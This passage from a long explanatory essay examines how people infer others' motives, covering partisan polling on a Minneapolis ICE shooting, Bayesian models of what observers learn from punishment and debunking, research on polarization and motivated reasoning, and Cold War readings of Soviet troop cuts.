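| Good was trying to run over an agent | 25% | 3% | 53% |
| ICE acted unprofessionally | 53% | 90% | 17% |

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about as much over the collision as over the motive. They were 54 percentage points apart on whether the car hit an agent and 50 points apart on whether Good was trying to run one over. If unsure respondents are counted with those who said no, a random Democrat and a random Republican would agree about the collision 37 percent of the time and about her intent 47 percent of the time. Two random Democrats would agree about her intent 94 percent of the time, but two random Republicans would agree only half the time, because Republicans were almost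 evenly divided.

The disagreement about the collision probably does not explain the whole disagreement about motive. Even among people who believed that the car hit an agent, Republicans seem to have been more likely than Democrats to think Good was trying to run someone over. Only 3 percent of Democrats thought this was her aim, so among the 13 percent who believed in the collision, at most about a quarter can have thought so. Among Republicans, 67 percent believed in the collision and 53 percent in the aim. At least 20 percent of all Republicans must therefore have believed both, which is 30 percent of those who believed in the collision.

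The true share was almost certainly much higher than 30 percent. That minimum assumes that every Republican who did not report a collision still thought Good was trying to run someone over, which is hard to imagine. So Democrats and Republicans who agreed on whether there was a collision still tended to disagree about what Good intended. A frame-by-frame analysis that proved or ruled out a collision would probably have reduced the disagreement about her motive without ending it.

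Beliefs about what Good intended may also shape beliefs about what happened. Someone who is sure that she wanted to hit the agent has a reason to think that she did, especially when the video is unclear. The protest experiment suggests that this happens, because what people were told about who the protesters were changed what they reported the protesters doing. The poll asked all its questions at the same time, so it can't show which belief came first.

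### What watching the videos changed

Seventy-eight percent of Democrats and 71 percent of Republicans had already seen video of the shooting. They had chosen to watch it or had come across it in the news they followed, so comparing them with people who hadn't seen it would reveal little about the effect of watching.

But the second poll also included an experiment. Before asking about the encounter, YouGov offered a randomly chosen half of the respondents two brief videos of it, and 90 percent of that half agreed to watch. YouGov then compared those who had watched with the half who weren't offered the videos.

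| Answer | No offer of videos | Watched during the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans: Good did not threaten agents | 9% | 24% |
| Republicans: she was not trying to run over an agent | 14% | 23% |
| Republicans: the shooting was not justified | 16% | 24% |
| Democrats: she did not follow orders | 27% | 47% |
| Independents: she was not trying to run over an agent | 49% | 61% |
| Independents: she did not follow orders | 45% | 65% |

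Watching the videos made some people in each party more willing to accept a claim that was awkward for their own side. Republicans became more likely to say that Good had posed no threat, and Democrats became more likely to say that she had disobeyed the agents. The Democrats changed their view of what she did, which the videos show fairly directly, but the Republicans also changed their view of what she was trying to do.

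The comparison leaves out people who declined to watch, and they may have been unusual, but this can't account for much of the difference. Of the Republicans offered the video, 93 percent accepted. Even if none of the rest would have said that Good was not trying to run over an agent, the figure for all Republicans offered the video would be 21 percent, still above 14 percent. The same calculation for Democrats on whether she followed orders gives 42 percent, compared with 27 percent.

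More surprisingly, the videos also changed the views of some people who had seen the shooting before. Among Republicans who had, 23 percent of those who watched again said that Good was not trying to run over an agent, compared with 12 percent of those who weren't offered the videos. Their earlier viewing may have come with a commentator's explanation, or they may have seen only a distant clip like the one Trump posted. People also have a reason to look closely when a survey is about to ask them questions. A single poll can't show whether the change lasted once they went back to their usual sources of news.

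The effect was small compared with the difference between the parties. After watching the same two videos, 61 percent of independents and 23 percent of Republicans said that Good was not trying to run anyone over. The experiment also makes the two January polls harder to compare. The share of Americans who thought the shooting was not justified rose from 50 to 56 percent in a week, but some of that rise may have come from YouGov showing the videos to nearly half of the second sample.

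### Whether the shooting was justified

Seth Stoughton, a law professor who studies policing, told FactCheck.org that people who agree on the facts can still draw different conclusions from them. Everyone might accept that Ross was beside the car rather than in front of it, and still disagree about whether he was in danger or whether deadly force was appropriate.

Stoughton listed three questions for investigators. Did the agent put himself in the car's path unnecessarily? Would a reasonable officer in his position have seen the car's movement as a threat of death or serious injury? If so, could he have dealt with the threat by stepping out of the way? None of these questions is about what Good was trying to do. The agent might reasonably have feared for his life even if she only wanted to leave, and he might have been able to move aside easily even if she wanted to hit him.

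The public argument seldom made this distinction. Noem went straight from Good's supposed attempt to kill to Ross's "defensive shots", and critics who thought Good was leaving usually treated that as enough to condemn Ross. In the second poll, 29 percent of Americans thought the shooting was justified and the same share thought Good had threatened agents, though these were not necessarily the same people. Black also warned of what psychologists call outcome bias. Viewers know how the encounter ended, and they tend to judge the result instead of the decision Ross made without knowing it.

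Investigators had far more evidence than the two early videos, including film that appeared to come from Ross's own phone, but not all of them had access to it. The FBI and Minnesota's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension began a joint investigation, but within a day the FBI had taken sole charge. Walz said a fair outcome now seemed very difficult because people in power had already passed judgment. In July, the county's chief prosecutor, Mary Moriarty, announced that federal officials had handed over hard drives of evidence they had previously withheld (Wermus, 2026, *Metro Surge shootings*). The state's investigation was still open in August (Blume, 2026, *ICE shootings*). A decision on charges was still pending in mid-September, when Sledge (2026) described it in *Decision on Charging Renee Good and Alex Pretti’s Killers Looms Over Minneapolis* as an issue in the election for the next county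 prosecutor.

Ross had still not been charged when Good's family filed two lawsuits on 1 October. One seeks damages from the United States for wrongful death. The other is against Ross, Noem and other officials, under an 1871 law aimed at the Ku Klux Klan. According to YAC News' *Renee Good's family sues ICE agent Jonathan Ross* (2026), the family alleges that the killing advanced a conspiracy against Somali and Hispanic Minnesotans. That claim depends on what the officials were trying to achieve in Minneapolis, so film of the shooting can do little to prove or disprove it.

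## Why the same punishment implies opposite motives to different observers

In the spring of 2024, students protested on many university campuses, and some university leaders broke up the protests and suspended students. Some observers thought this was fair and took it as a sign that the protests had broken reasonable rules. Others thought it was harsh and concluded that the leaders were biased against the students' cause, but didn't think worse of the protests. Observers disagreed just as sharply about leaders who punished nobody. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, offer an explanation that doesn't require anyone to be reasoning badly.

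Americans who watched the videos from Minneapolis disagreed partly about what had physically happened. On Radkani and colleagues' account, the campus observers could agree on what happened and on how people in authority make decisions, but would still reach opposite conclusions about the leaders' motives if they began with different beliefs about the protests. This is a difficulty for Armstrong's view, because people who share the same mental machinery may still disagree about motives.

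### What observers think an authority weighs

The explanation is a form of inverse planning. Radkani and colleagues propose that observers imagine an authority weighing three consequences of each possible response. One is what the authority gains or loses, since some punishments bring in money and others invite retaliation. Another is the harm to the person punished, which an enemy might welcome and a friend might want to prevent. The last is justice, meaning how well the response fits the wrong. Leaving out two constants that put the terms on a common scale, the value of a response p to the authority is:

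U(p) = α_target × U_target(p) + α_justice × U_justice(p) + α_self × U_self(p)

Each U measures one consequence, and each α measures how much the authority cares about it. U_target is zero when the authority does nothing and falls as the punishment gets harsher. An authority with a negative α_target therefore wants to hurt the target, one with a positive α_target wants to protect the target, and an impartial one has an α_target near zero. U_justice is highest when the response is proportionate and falls when it is too harsh or too lenient. The authority chooses p with probability proportional to exp(β × U(p)), the same rule Baker and colleagues used for circles in a maze.

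Whether a punishment is proportionate depends on how wrong the act was. An observer therefore has to infer the wrongness of the act and the authority's three weights together, because a harsh punishment could mean that the act was serious, that the authority had a grudge or that the authority stood to gain. What she already believes about one of these affects what she concludes about the others. The equation describes how observers imagine that authorities decide, so it can be accurate about observers even if authorities decide in some other way.

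### A worked example

Suppose Anna and Ben hear that a university has punished some protesters. Both think there is a 0.3 chance that the university's leaders are biased against the students. Anna thinks the protest was wrong with probability 0.8, and Ben thinks so with probability 0.2. They agree about how leaders behave. Fair leaders punish a wrong protest with probability 0.9 and an innocent one with probability 0.1, while biased leaders punish either kind with probability 0.9. (All of these figures are invented.)

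The leaders may be fair or biased, and the protest may be wrong or innocent, which gives four possibilities. Anna's prior for fair leaders and a wrong protest is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the other priors are calculated the same way. Bayes' rule then multiplies each prior by the probability of punishment in that case.

| Possibility | Chance of punishment | Anna's prior | Anna's product | Ben's prior | Ben's product |
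|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair leaders, wrong protest | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.504 | 0.14 | 0.126 |
| Fair leaders, innocent protest | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.56 | 0.056 |
| Biased leaders, wrong protest | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.216 | 0.06 | 0.054 |
| Biased leaders, innocent protest | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.054 | 0.24 | 0.216 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.788 | 1.00 | 0.452 |

The new probability of bias is the sum of the two products for biased leaders, divided by the total. The new probability that the protest was wrong is the sum of the two products for a wrong protest, divided by the same total.

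- Anna, bias: (0.216 + 0.054) / 0.788 = 0.34
- Ben, bias: (0.054 + 0.216) / 0.452 = 0.60
- Anna, wrong protest: (0.504 + 0.216) / 0.788 = 0.91
- Ben, wrong protest: (0.126 + 0.054) / 0.452 = 0.40

Anna hardly changes her opinion of the leaders, because she expected even fair leaders to punish this protest. Ben expected fair leaders to leave the students alone, so bias becomes the most likely explanation for the punishment. He does respond to the evidence about the protest, which he now thinks is twice as likely to have been wrong. But the gap between him and Anna on that question only narrows from 0.60 to 0.52, and they now disagree about the leaders, whom they had judged identically.

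Seeing more punishments wouldn't make Anna and Ben agree. If the leaders kept punishing protests like this one, both would eventually rule out the combination of fair leaders and innocent protests. But punishment is equally likely under the other three combinations, so repetition can't distinguish between them. Anna would end up with a probability of 0.35 that the leaders are biased and 0.93 that the protests are wrong, while Ben's would be 0.68 and 0.45. They would need a different kind of evidence, such as how the leaders treat an equally disruptive protest for a cause the leaders support.

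### Experiments in invented societies

Radkani and colleagues tested their model in three experiments with 1,254 American adults. People already have opinions about real protests and universities, so the researchers invented six societies with unfamiliar acts and punishments. In one, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants used seven-point scales to rate how wrong the act was, how much the authority cared about justice, how biased the authority was for or against the target, and how selfish the authority was. They gave these ratings before the authority chose a response and again after learning of each possible choice.

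The first experiment, with 358 people, varied what participants knew about the act and about the authority's concern for justice. When they learned that the act was wrong, they rated an authority who punished it about 2.2 points higher on concern for justice than one who did nothing. When they learned that it was harmless, they rated the punisher about 1.5 points lower.

Punishment also affected what people thought of the act, mainly when they trusted the authority and had no prior view of the act. If they knew only that the authority cared about justice, they rated an act 1.3 points more wrong when the authority punished it than when the authority let it go. If they knew that the authority didn't particularly care about justice, the difference was about 0.7 points. Radkani and colleagues describe this as a failure to communicate wrongness, but the effect was still about half as large. When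 participants already believed the act was harmless, the difference was only about 0.3 points.

In the second experiment, with 535 participants, the authority was sometimes the target's ally or competitor. Participants learned more about the act from unexpected responses, such as an ally punishing or a competitor doing nothing. This result was clear when they knew nothing else about the authority, but borderline when they already knew that the authority cared about justice (p = 0.057).

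The third experiment, with 361 people, varied whether punishing harmed or benefited the authority. As expected, participants judged authorities less selfish when they acted against their own interest. But they also judged unjust authorities more selfish, to an extent that the model couldn't explain. People may treat unfairness as a kind of selfishness. If so, some people who accuse a political decision-maker of self-interest may mean that the decision was unfair, without having any particular idea of what the decision-maker gained.

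To test how well the model generalised, the researchers set its parameters using only the first experiment and then used it to predict how beliefs would change in the other two. They compared it with simpler formulas that predicted each belief separately, either from the harm to the target or from that harm and the authority's own gain or loss. The table gives the correlations between these predictions and participants' average changes in belief.

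| Belief about | Full model | Harm to target | Harm to target and authority's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Concern for justice | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Bias | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Selfishness | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The full model did best on every question, even though it used one set of parameters for all four, while each simpler formula was fitted to just one. Still, the simpler formulas were rather weak alternatives, because a formula that uses only the punishment can't predict that the same punishment will raise trust in one case and lower it in another. Radkani and colleagues also tried adding participants' earlier beliefs to the formulas, and the full model still did best in the first experiment. But they added those beliefs as separate predictors. A formula in which the effect of punishment depended on earlier beliefs might have come closer,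 without assuming that anyone does inverse planning. As with the mazes, a good fit to average answers also doesn't show how far individuals agreed.

### Four days of punishment

In a fourth experiment, Radkani and colleagues tested whether repeated punishment brings people's views closer together. They told 57 people that daxing was harmful and wrong, and 56 others that it was harmless. Another 52 learned nothing about daxing but were led to believe that the authority cared about justice. Everyone then read that the authority had harshly punished someone for daxing on four consecutive days.

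People who started out knowing that daxing was wrong and people who started out trusting the authority ended up almost in agreement. They were 0.05 points apart on the wrongness of daxing and 0.31 points apart on the authority's concern for justice. From the punishments, the first group had learned that the authority cared about justice, and the second had learned that daxing was wrong.

After the four punishments, people with opposite views of daxing were still 2.0 points apart on whether it was wrong. They were also 1.7 points apart on whether the authority cared about justice, although both groups had started out unsure about that. Like Anna and Ben, they came to disagree about the authority's motives because they already disagreed about the act.

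Participants in these experiments had no stake in daxing, and the researchers gave them their starting beliefs. Nobody measured what campus observers believed before the suspensions. On a real campus, the two sides would probably already trust the leaders to different degrees, which the example of Anna and Ben leaves out. Radkani and colleagues did find some sign that people's real attitudes follow the same pattern. Participants who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism, a measure that includes deference to authority and a wish to punish people who break social rules, thought from the outset that the invented authorities were slightly more just and the acts slightly more wrong. These differences persisted after a harsh punishment for a moderately wrong act.

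People may also start out doubting the impartiality of punishers from the other side because they know how such punishers behave. In *Divided We Act*, Dimant, Gelfand and colleagues (2026) had 2,400 Americans divide money between people with opposing politics. Some divisions were public, and partisan observers could punish the people who made them. The more polarised the observers were, the less equal the public divisions became, because participants expected, correctly, to be punished even for being fair.

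In MIT's *Learning from punishment*, Saxe advises authorities to make clear that they care about the person they are punishing and that the punishment is proportionate. This should help with people who are unsure about the act, but is less likely to help with someone like Ben, who thinks any punishment would be disproportionate. Punishing less might reassure him, but could make people like Anna suspect the leaders were protecting the protesters. *A computational model of strategic punishment in divided societies* explores this dilemma by simulating two kinds of authority, one that wants to shape the audience's moral beliefs and another that wants the audience to think well of it.

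### Debunking and the spread of distrust

Authorities also try to settle disputes by debunking, which means publicly declaring that a claim is false. Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe (2024), in *How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief polarization*, adapted an early version of the punishment model to this case. The authority either debunks a claim or says nothing, and the value of each action a is:

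U(a) = α_target × U_target(a) + α_accuracy × U_accuracy(a)

Debunking harms the side that made the claim, so U_target is −1 for debunking and 0 for silence. U_accuracy depends on L, the probability that the claim is true. Debunking carries a penalty of L, since it is a mistake if the claim is true, and silence carries a penalty of 1 − L. With the same choice rule as before, and β set at 10, the probability of debunking is:

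P(debunk) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × [α_accuracy × (1 − 2L) − α_target]))

An impartial authority that cares a great deal about accuracy (α_accuracy = 0.8, α_target = 0) would debunk a claim about 99 percent of the time if the claim was 20 percent likely to be true, but less than 1 percent of the time if it was 80 percent likely. An authority that cares little about accuracy (α_accuracy = 0.2) and is biased against the people making the claim (α_target = −0.3) would debunk the unlikely claim 99 percent of the time and the likely one 86 percent of the time. A debunking is therefore strong evidence that the claim is false if it comes from the impartial authority, but hardly any evidence if it comes from the biased one. Observers must use the same debunking to judge both whether the claim is true and which kind of authority they are dealing with.

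Radkani and colleagues simulated pairs of groups that disagreed about a topic, such as whether an election was stolen. One group thought that claims from one side were 80 percent likely to be true on average, and the other thought they were 20 percent likely. Both groups began with the same beliefs about the authority. Across pairs, the researchers varied five things: how certain the groups were about the topic, how accurate and how biased they thought the authority was, and how certain they were of each of those two judgments. Each had three settings, which made 3⁵ = 243 pairs. Every pair watched the authority debunk five claims, all from the same side.

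The groups came to agree about the topic in only a minority of cases. Agreement was more likely if they were unsure of their original views and confident that the authority cared about accuracy. It also helped if they believed the authority was impartial or, better still, favoured the side it was debunking. When Fox News announced in 2020 that Joe Biden had won Arizona, for example, viewers could hardly attribute this to a liberal bias. In the experiments on punishment, an ally's decision to punish was persuasive for the same reason.

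Even an authority with a friendly reputation can lose the trust of the side whose claims it debunks. In some simulations, the groups thought the authority favoured that side but weren't certain of it. The people on that side then quickly decided that the authority was against them, and went on believing the claims. To keep their trust, an authority needs a reputation for favouring them that is strong enough to survive the debunking.

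Agreement was hardest when both groups were sure of their views and unsure about the authority. The believers then kept their belief and concluded that the authority was biased and cared nothing for accuracy, while the doubters came to think it cared a lot. In a few simulations the groups also moved further apart on the topic, because belief in the claims fell in both groups but fell more among the doubters.

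The low rate of agreement in these simulations doesn't mean that debunking usually fails in practice. The 243 pairs weight every combination of settings equally, including some that may be rare among real people. They also assume five debunkings in a row. When the researchers tried one debunking and four silences, starting from beliefs that had previously led to agreement, the groups agreed again, but this time that the claims were probably true, because the authority's silence about the other four claims had counted as evidence for them.

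The researchers also simulated how distrust might spread. They kept each pair's final opinions of the authority and introduced a related topic. Both groups began with the same view of this topic: they thought claims from one side were 50 percent likely to be true, but were very unsure of that estimate. After five more debunkings by the same authority, the groups disagreed about the new topic by a median of 8 percentage points and at most by about 30. The typical gap is fairly small, but it appeared between groups that had started out in agreement on the topic. Occasionally the authority was persuasive on the new topic and regained the trust it had lost.

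Radkani and colleagues say that the main limitation of the simulations is that nobody had compared them with what people conclude from debunking. The experiments on punishment published the following year support the general approach, but their participants judged whether Paji was fair and never had to give up a political belief, such as the belief that their candidate had won.

### When the same evidence pushes people in opposite directions

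Anna and Ben moved in the same direction on both questions, though by different amounts. Political disagreement often looks worse, with each side becoming more convinced of its own view. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 67 percent of Americans said that partisans disagree about basic facts mainly because they interpret the same information differently. One might naturally suspect that at least one side is interpreting it irrationally.

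A theorem supports that suspicion for a single question. Suppose the possible answers run from liberal to conservative. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved in 2013 that if a liberal and a conservative both update by Bayes' rule and agree on how likely the evidence would be under each answer, the same evidence can't shift the whole of the liberal's beliefs towards the liberal end and the whole of the conservative's towards the conservative end. Danenberg proves that such opposite shifts can happen on every question at once when people are thinking about two or more.

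In Danenberg's example, two people want to know the best policies on the economy and on immigration. The more liberal person gives a probability of 3/8 to liberal policies being best on both, 1/8 to conservative policies being best on both, and 1/4 to each of the mixed combinations, so the liberal answer on each issue has a probability of 5/8. The more conservative person has the same probabilities with the labels reversed. Then both learn only that the mixed combinations are wrong. The liberal's probability for the liberal answer on each issue rises from 5/8 to 3/4, while the conservative's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. They now disagree more, although neither made a mistake and the evidence favoured neither side.

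With two questions that have two answers each, this is essentially the only kind of evidence that can lastingly push people apart on both. It links the questions without revealing which linked pair of answers is correct. For larger problems with two questions, Danenberg proves that the evidence must leave the extreme answers to each question open, not point clearly towards one end overall, and not imply that a high answer to one question goes with a low answer to the other. At least one alternative must also remain indistinguishable from the truth however much evidence accumulates, because otherwise both people would eventually learn the truth.

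Punishment could meet these conditions if people suspected deliberate repression. Suppose that fair leaders punish only wrong protests, and repressive leaders punish only innocent ones, perhaps because innocent protests embarrass them. A punishment then means either that fair leaders punished a wrong protest or that repressive leaders punished an innocent one. Anna has the same starting beliefs as before, but Ben now begins with a 0.7 chance that the leaders are repressive. After the punishment, Anna thinks there is a 0.90 chance that the protest was wrong and a 0.10 chance that the leaders are repressive. For Ben, those chances are 0.10 and 0.90. The punishment has made Ben more convinced that the protest was innocent.

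In Radkani and colleagues' experiments, punishing an act did not make people think better of it. They say their model would predict that effect only if it included observers who believe that an authority can gain from suppressing what is right. People living under a dictatorship might well believe this, as might some partisans when the other party is in power.

Danenberg's results also limit how much disagreement shared evidence can cause among rational people. In the example about policies, the liberal's probability that conservative policies are best on both issues rises from 1/8 to 1/4, because the evidence rules out the mixed combinations. So the two people move apart on each issue separately, but both come to see that combination as more likely. Danenberg proves that shared evidence can't lastingly drive Bayesian observers apart on all such combinations. If pollsters found partisans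 moving apart in this way, it would be harder to explain by rational updating, but pollsters usually ask about one issue at a time.

*Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary people polarise, as a proof shows rational people can. It gave 314 Americans an invented medical case in which a patient had one of four diseases, grouped into two types, and two tests gave contradictory results. Participants had seen different figures for how common each disease was. Given those figures, an ideal reasoner who started out 65 percent confident that the disease was of one type should have become 83 percent confident, and one who started at 35 percent should have fallen to 17 percent.

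Forty-five percent of participants became surer of their original view, compared with 31 percent in a control group whose test results should have changed nothing. But the participants' average change in certainty was no larger than the control group's, and they polarised less than perfect reasoners would have. In the best-fitting model, people consider only two explanations at a time, so limited attention may sometimes prevent disagreements that more thorough reasoning would produce.

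### Different starting points or wishful thinking

Ben is rational only in the sense that he updated his beliefs correctly, which doesn't establish whether the campus leaders were biased. Radkani and colleagues make the same point about their simulations, in which the debunked claims could be true, false or uncertain. The model also doesn't explain why Ben started at 0.2. He may have been to many protests and found them harmless. He may also support the students' cause and want to believe that they did nothing wrong.

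These two cases are hard to tell apart. Suppose that Ben's experience justifies even odds that the protest was wrong, but his sympathy for the students leads him to divide those odds by four. He then believes it was wrong with probability 0.2, and he draws the same conclusions from the punishment as he would if his experience had justified that probability. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* proves a general result of this kind, using a model in which people want to be accurate but also want to reach certain conclusions. For each such person, there is an unmotivated reasoner with different priors who would hold identical beliefs after any evidence.

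If the model is right, comparing how Democrats and Republicans react to the same news can't reveal whether either group is using motivated reasoning. Showing that Bayes' rule fits their reactions can't rule it out either. Radkani and colleagues showed that people can disagree about a punisher's motives without motivated reasoning, since nobody in their experiments had a reason to want daxing to be harmless. They didn't show that the disagreement about the campus protests also arose without it.

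People's beliefs about the act and the authority change together, but this isn't decisive either, because wishful thinking has the same effect in Little (2019), *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*. Someone who wants to think well of a politician has to explain the bad news about him, and can do so by deciding that the newspapers are biased. A supporter who wants a student to be innocent has a similar reason to decide that the university is biased.

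One way around the problem is to look at how people reach a conclusion. Researchers who study AI systems face the same difficulty, and *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) recommends this approach. An analyst with a strong prior and one looking for evidence to support a preferred conclusion may reach the same verdict on reports of election irregularities, but they should differ in how they handle the evidence.

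Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found a way to do this with people by varying the order of the evidence. A Bayesian reaches the same final belief whichever of two pieces of information comes first. But if learning that your party supports a policy makes you want to like it, you may skim over the arguments against it. That can only happen if you learn of the party's support first.

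They first tested this on 1,500 Democrats and Republicans, who considered real ballot measures such as a 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each measure had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show either Democrats in favour and Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants were about 12 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a measure when their own party's politicians supported it than when the other party's did. Seeing a good argument for the measure, rather than one against it, made a difference of only about 5 points. Participants seem to have treated the party endorsement as information about whether they would like the measure, though many people would call this blind partisanship. The endorsement had no more effect when it came before the argument than when it came after, and the data ruled out even a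 1-point increase.

In a second experiment, another 1,500 people had to write an argument for or against each measure, with the side chosen at random. This time it mattered whether they learned their side before or after reading the evidence. Those who learned it afterwards ended up about 7 points more supportive if they had argued in favour than if they had argued against. Among those who learned it beforehand, the difference was almost 12 points. Knowing their side in advance apparently changed how they took in the evidence, though the researchers found no clear sign that it changed what they remembered.

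The method can't detect every kind of wishful thinking. If Ben's sympathies affected only his starting point, he would show no effect of order. The ballot measures were also fairly obscure, because well-known issues are already associated with a party. But the experiments suggest that people can follow their party without distorting the evidence, and that they start to distort it when they have to defend a position.

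Other tests gave mixed results. In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) told some people a fact that bore on a political belief, and asked others what they would believe if the same fact were true. According to Little and Nunnari, people changed their views less when the fact was real, especially if it was unwelcome. This looks like motivated reasoning, though people may also overestimate how open-minded they would be. Gelpí and colleagues studied another 1,206 participants and tried to give some of them a motive by presenting a problem with one possible cause that would raise their taxes. This had no clear effect on how they updated their beliefs, and models that included motivated reasoning fitted worse than those without it.

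Analytic thinking doesn't seem to make partisans better at fooling themselves, either. In *Bayesian or biased?*, people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up with political beliefs closer to an unbiased Bayesian's. Strong evidence can also change loyal supporters' views. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, studied a British survey that was under way when a video unexpectedly emerged in the Partygate scandal, over parties in government buildings during the pandemic. Even the governing party's supporters rated the government's performance lower afterwards. Onishi argues that partisans have less room for motivated reasoning when the misconduct is severe, the evidence is clear, and responsibility is obvious. A campus suspension is different because people mainly dispute whether the leaders did anything wrong.

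Little and Nunnari suspect that activists and politicians are more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend more of their time arguing. This would fit the studies by Reeder and colleagues, in which mostly people highly involved in an issue attributed worse motives to those who disagreed with them. But the people in the experiment argued for a side chosen at random, while activists choose their own, often because of what they already believe. Activists' prior beliefs and wishes would usually favour the same conclusion, so it is hard to say how much each contributes to their suspicion of the other side.

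## How Cold War rivals read each other's concessions

Governments also judge their rivals' motives, and their mistakes can do far more harm than activists' mistakes. In May 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men within a year. TIME's *Fat Man's Challenge* reported that the British thought this could be as much as a third of Soviet uniformed manpower, and called the West's response "confused, contradictory and uncertain". John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, thought the Soviet leaders needed the men in factories and on farms, though a cut that large might have meant that they wanted peace. He said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

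### Dulles's view of the Soviet Union

In *The belief system and national images*, Holsti (1962) examined how Dulles's general beliefs affected his interpretation of Soviet actions. Holsti collected 434 documents from Dulles's years in office, 1953 to 1959, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress. He split Dulles's statements about the Soviet Union into 3,584 short assertions, so a sentence calling it hostile and opposed to American interests would count as two. He scored each assertion on one of four scales.

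| Subject of the assertion | Scale | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet policy | Friendly to hostile | 2,246 |
| Soviet capabilities | Strong to weak | 732 |
| Soviet success | Satisfied to frustrated | 290 |
| The Soviet Union in general | Good to bad | 316 |

Holsti grouped the scores into half-year periods and correlated them. In periods when Dulles described Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to describe the country as weaker and more frustrated. His general opinion of it stayed very low and barely correlated with how hostile he thought its policy was. So Dulles noticed when Soviet behaviour softened, but he attributed the change to weakness and frustration, which gave him no reason to think better of the people responsible for it.

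Political psychologists use the term "inherent bad faith model" for the assumption that a rival is permanently hostile. Someone who holds it treats any friendly act as a trick or a sign of weakness, or ignores it. *The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* describes a similar habit in Dulles's public arguments about disarmament and about the Soviet "peace offensive" that followed Stalin's death. He could reinterpret whatever seemed to count against his position as support for it.

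Holsti's evidence has some limits. A secretary of state chooses his public words partly to influence Congress and allies, and Dulles had reason to fear that both would spend less on defence if he praised the Soviet Union. Holsti had only about a dozen half-year periods to compare. An opinion that hardly changes, for whatever reason, is also unlikely to correlate with anything. And Dulles may have linked softer Soviet policy to weakness because the two really were linked. When the Soviet Union cut another 300,000 troops in January 1958, it was short of workers and could use the money for industry, according to RallyPoint's *Soviet Union announces troop reduction*.

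Dulles had not always distrusted the Soviet Union. During the Second World War he hoped it would cooperate with the United States afterwards, and he became suspicious mostly after the Yalta conference of 1945, according to American Heritage's *Which Way America*. Ullrich finds in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* that Dulles and President Eisenhower changed their view of the Soviet Union in 1956, three years after Stalin's death. Dulles was therefore slow to change his mind, but not completely closed to doing so.

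Dulles may not have wanted a deal in any case. By May 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. Matthew Evangelista argues from declassified documents that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time. If he is right, a more generous reading of Soviet motives might have changed nothing, and Dulles's public suspicion is harder to interpret, because a government that doesn't want a treaty will find it convenient to doubt the other side's sincerity.

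### What a troop cut can reveal

The inherent bad faith model is easier to assess as a claim about likelihoods. In the form of Bayes' rule that uses odds,

odds of friendly after the concession = odds of friendly before × P(concession | friendly) / P(concession | hostile)

If a hostile rival would be just as likely as a friendly one to make the concession, even a perfectly rational observer would learn nothing from it about the rival's motive.

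Weakness can make a hostile government more likely to make concessions, which brings its behavior closer to that of a friendly one. In an invented example, an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the Soviet leaders are friendly, a 60 percent chance that they are hostile and strong, and a 30 percent chance that they are hostile and weak. He expects a friendly government to cut its army with probability 0.6, a strong hostile one with probability 0.1, and a weak hostile one with probability 0.6 because it can't afford the soldiers. After a cut, the probability that the leaders are friendly rises from 10 to 20 percent, and the probability that they are hostile and weak rises from 30 to 60 percent. The official has learned something about Soviet goodwill and much more about Soviet weakness, much as Dulles seems to have done.

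If the official had been certain beforehand that hostile leaders would be weak, the cut wouldn't have raised the probability that the leaders were friendly. So someone who already believes the enemy's system is failing can attribute every concession to weakness.

If friendly and hostile governments are equally likely to cut their armies, they are also equally likely not to, so neither a cut nor a refusal to cut is evidence of motive. Suspicious officials may overlook this and inconsistently dismiss a cut as a trick while counting a refusal as proof of hostility. Checking for this inconsistency is a fairer test of bad faith reasoning than asking whether an official distrusts the rival, since distrust may be justified.

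American officials applied similar reasoning to Soviet statements. In speeches in December 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that peaceful statements by NATO leaders had allowed his government to consider cutting its forces. An analysis in the records of the U.S. Department of State calls this acknowledgment unusual, and suggests that the Soviets may have made it with Western support for slowing defence efforts in mind.

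Khrushchev had given some grounds for that suspicion. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, quotes him telling the Danish prime minister in March 1956, "We will prove our peacefulness and thereby loosen up NATO." He expected Western governments to struggle to justify the alliance to their voters once the Soviet Union had disarmed unilaterally. Either a leader who feared NATO or one who wanted to attack its members might say this. Bowen nevertheless concludes that the Americans misread the 1956 cut.

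### The same picture from the other side

The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner heard Soviet citizens describe the United States much as Americans described the Soviet Union. He spoke Russian, and in the summer of 1960 he travelled around the Soviet Union talking to people he met. In *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961), he lists five things that each side believed about the other: that the other country was the aggressor, that its government exploited and deceived its people, that most of those people didn't really support their government, that the country could not be trusted, and that its policy was close to madness.

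Bronfenbrenner also describes American schoolchildren who saw photographs of Russian roads lined with young trees. Asked why the Russians had planted them, one child suggested it was to stop people seeing beyond the road, and another suggested it was to make work for prisoners. The children thought Americans planted trees along roads for shade or to keep down the dust.

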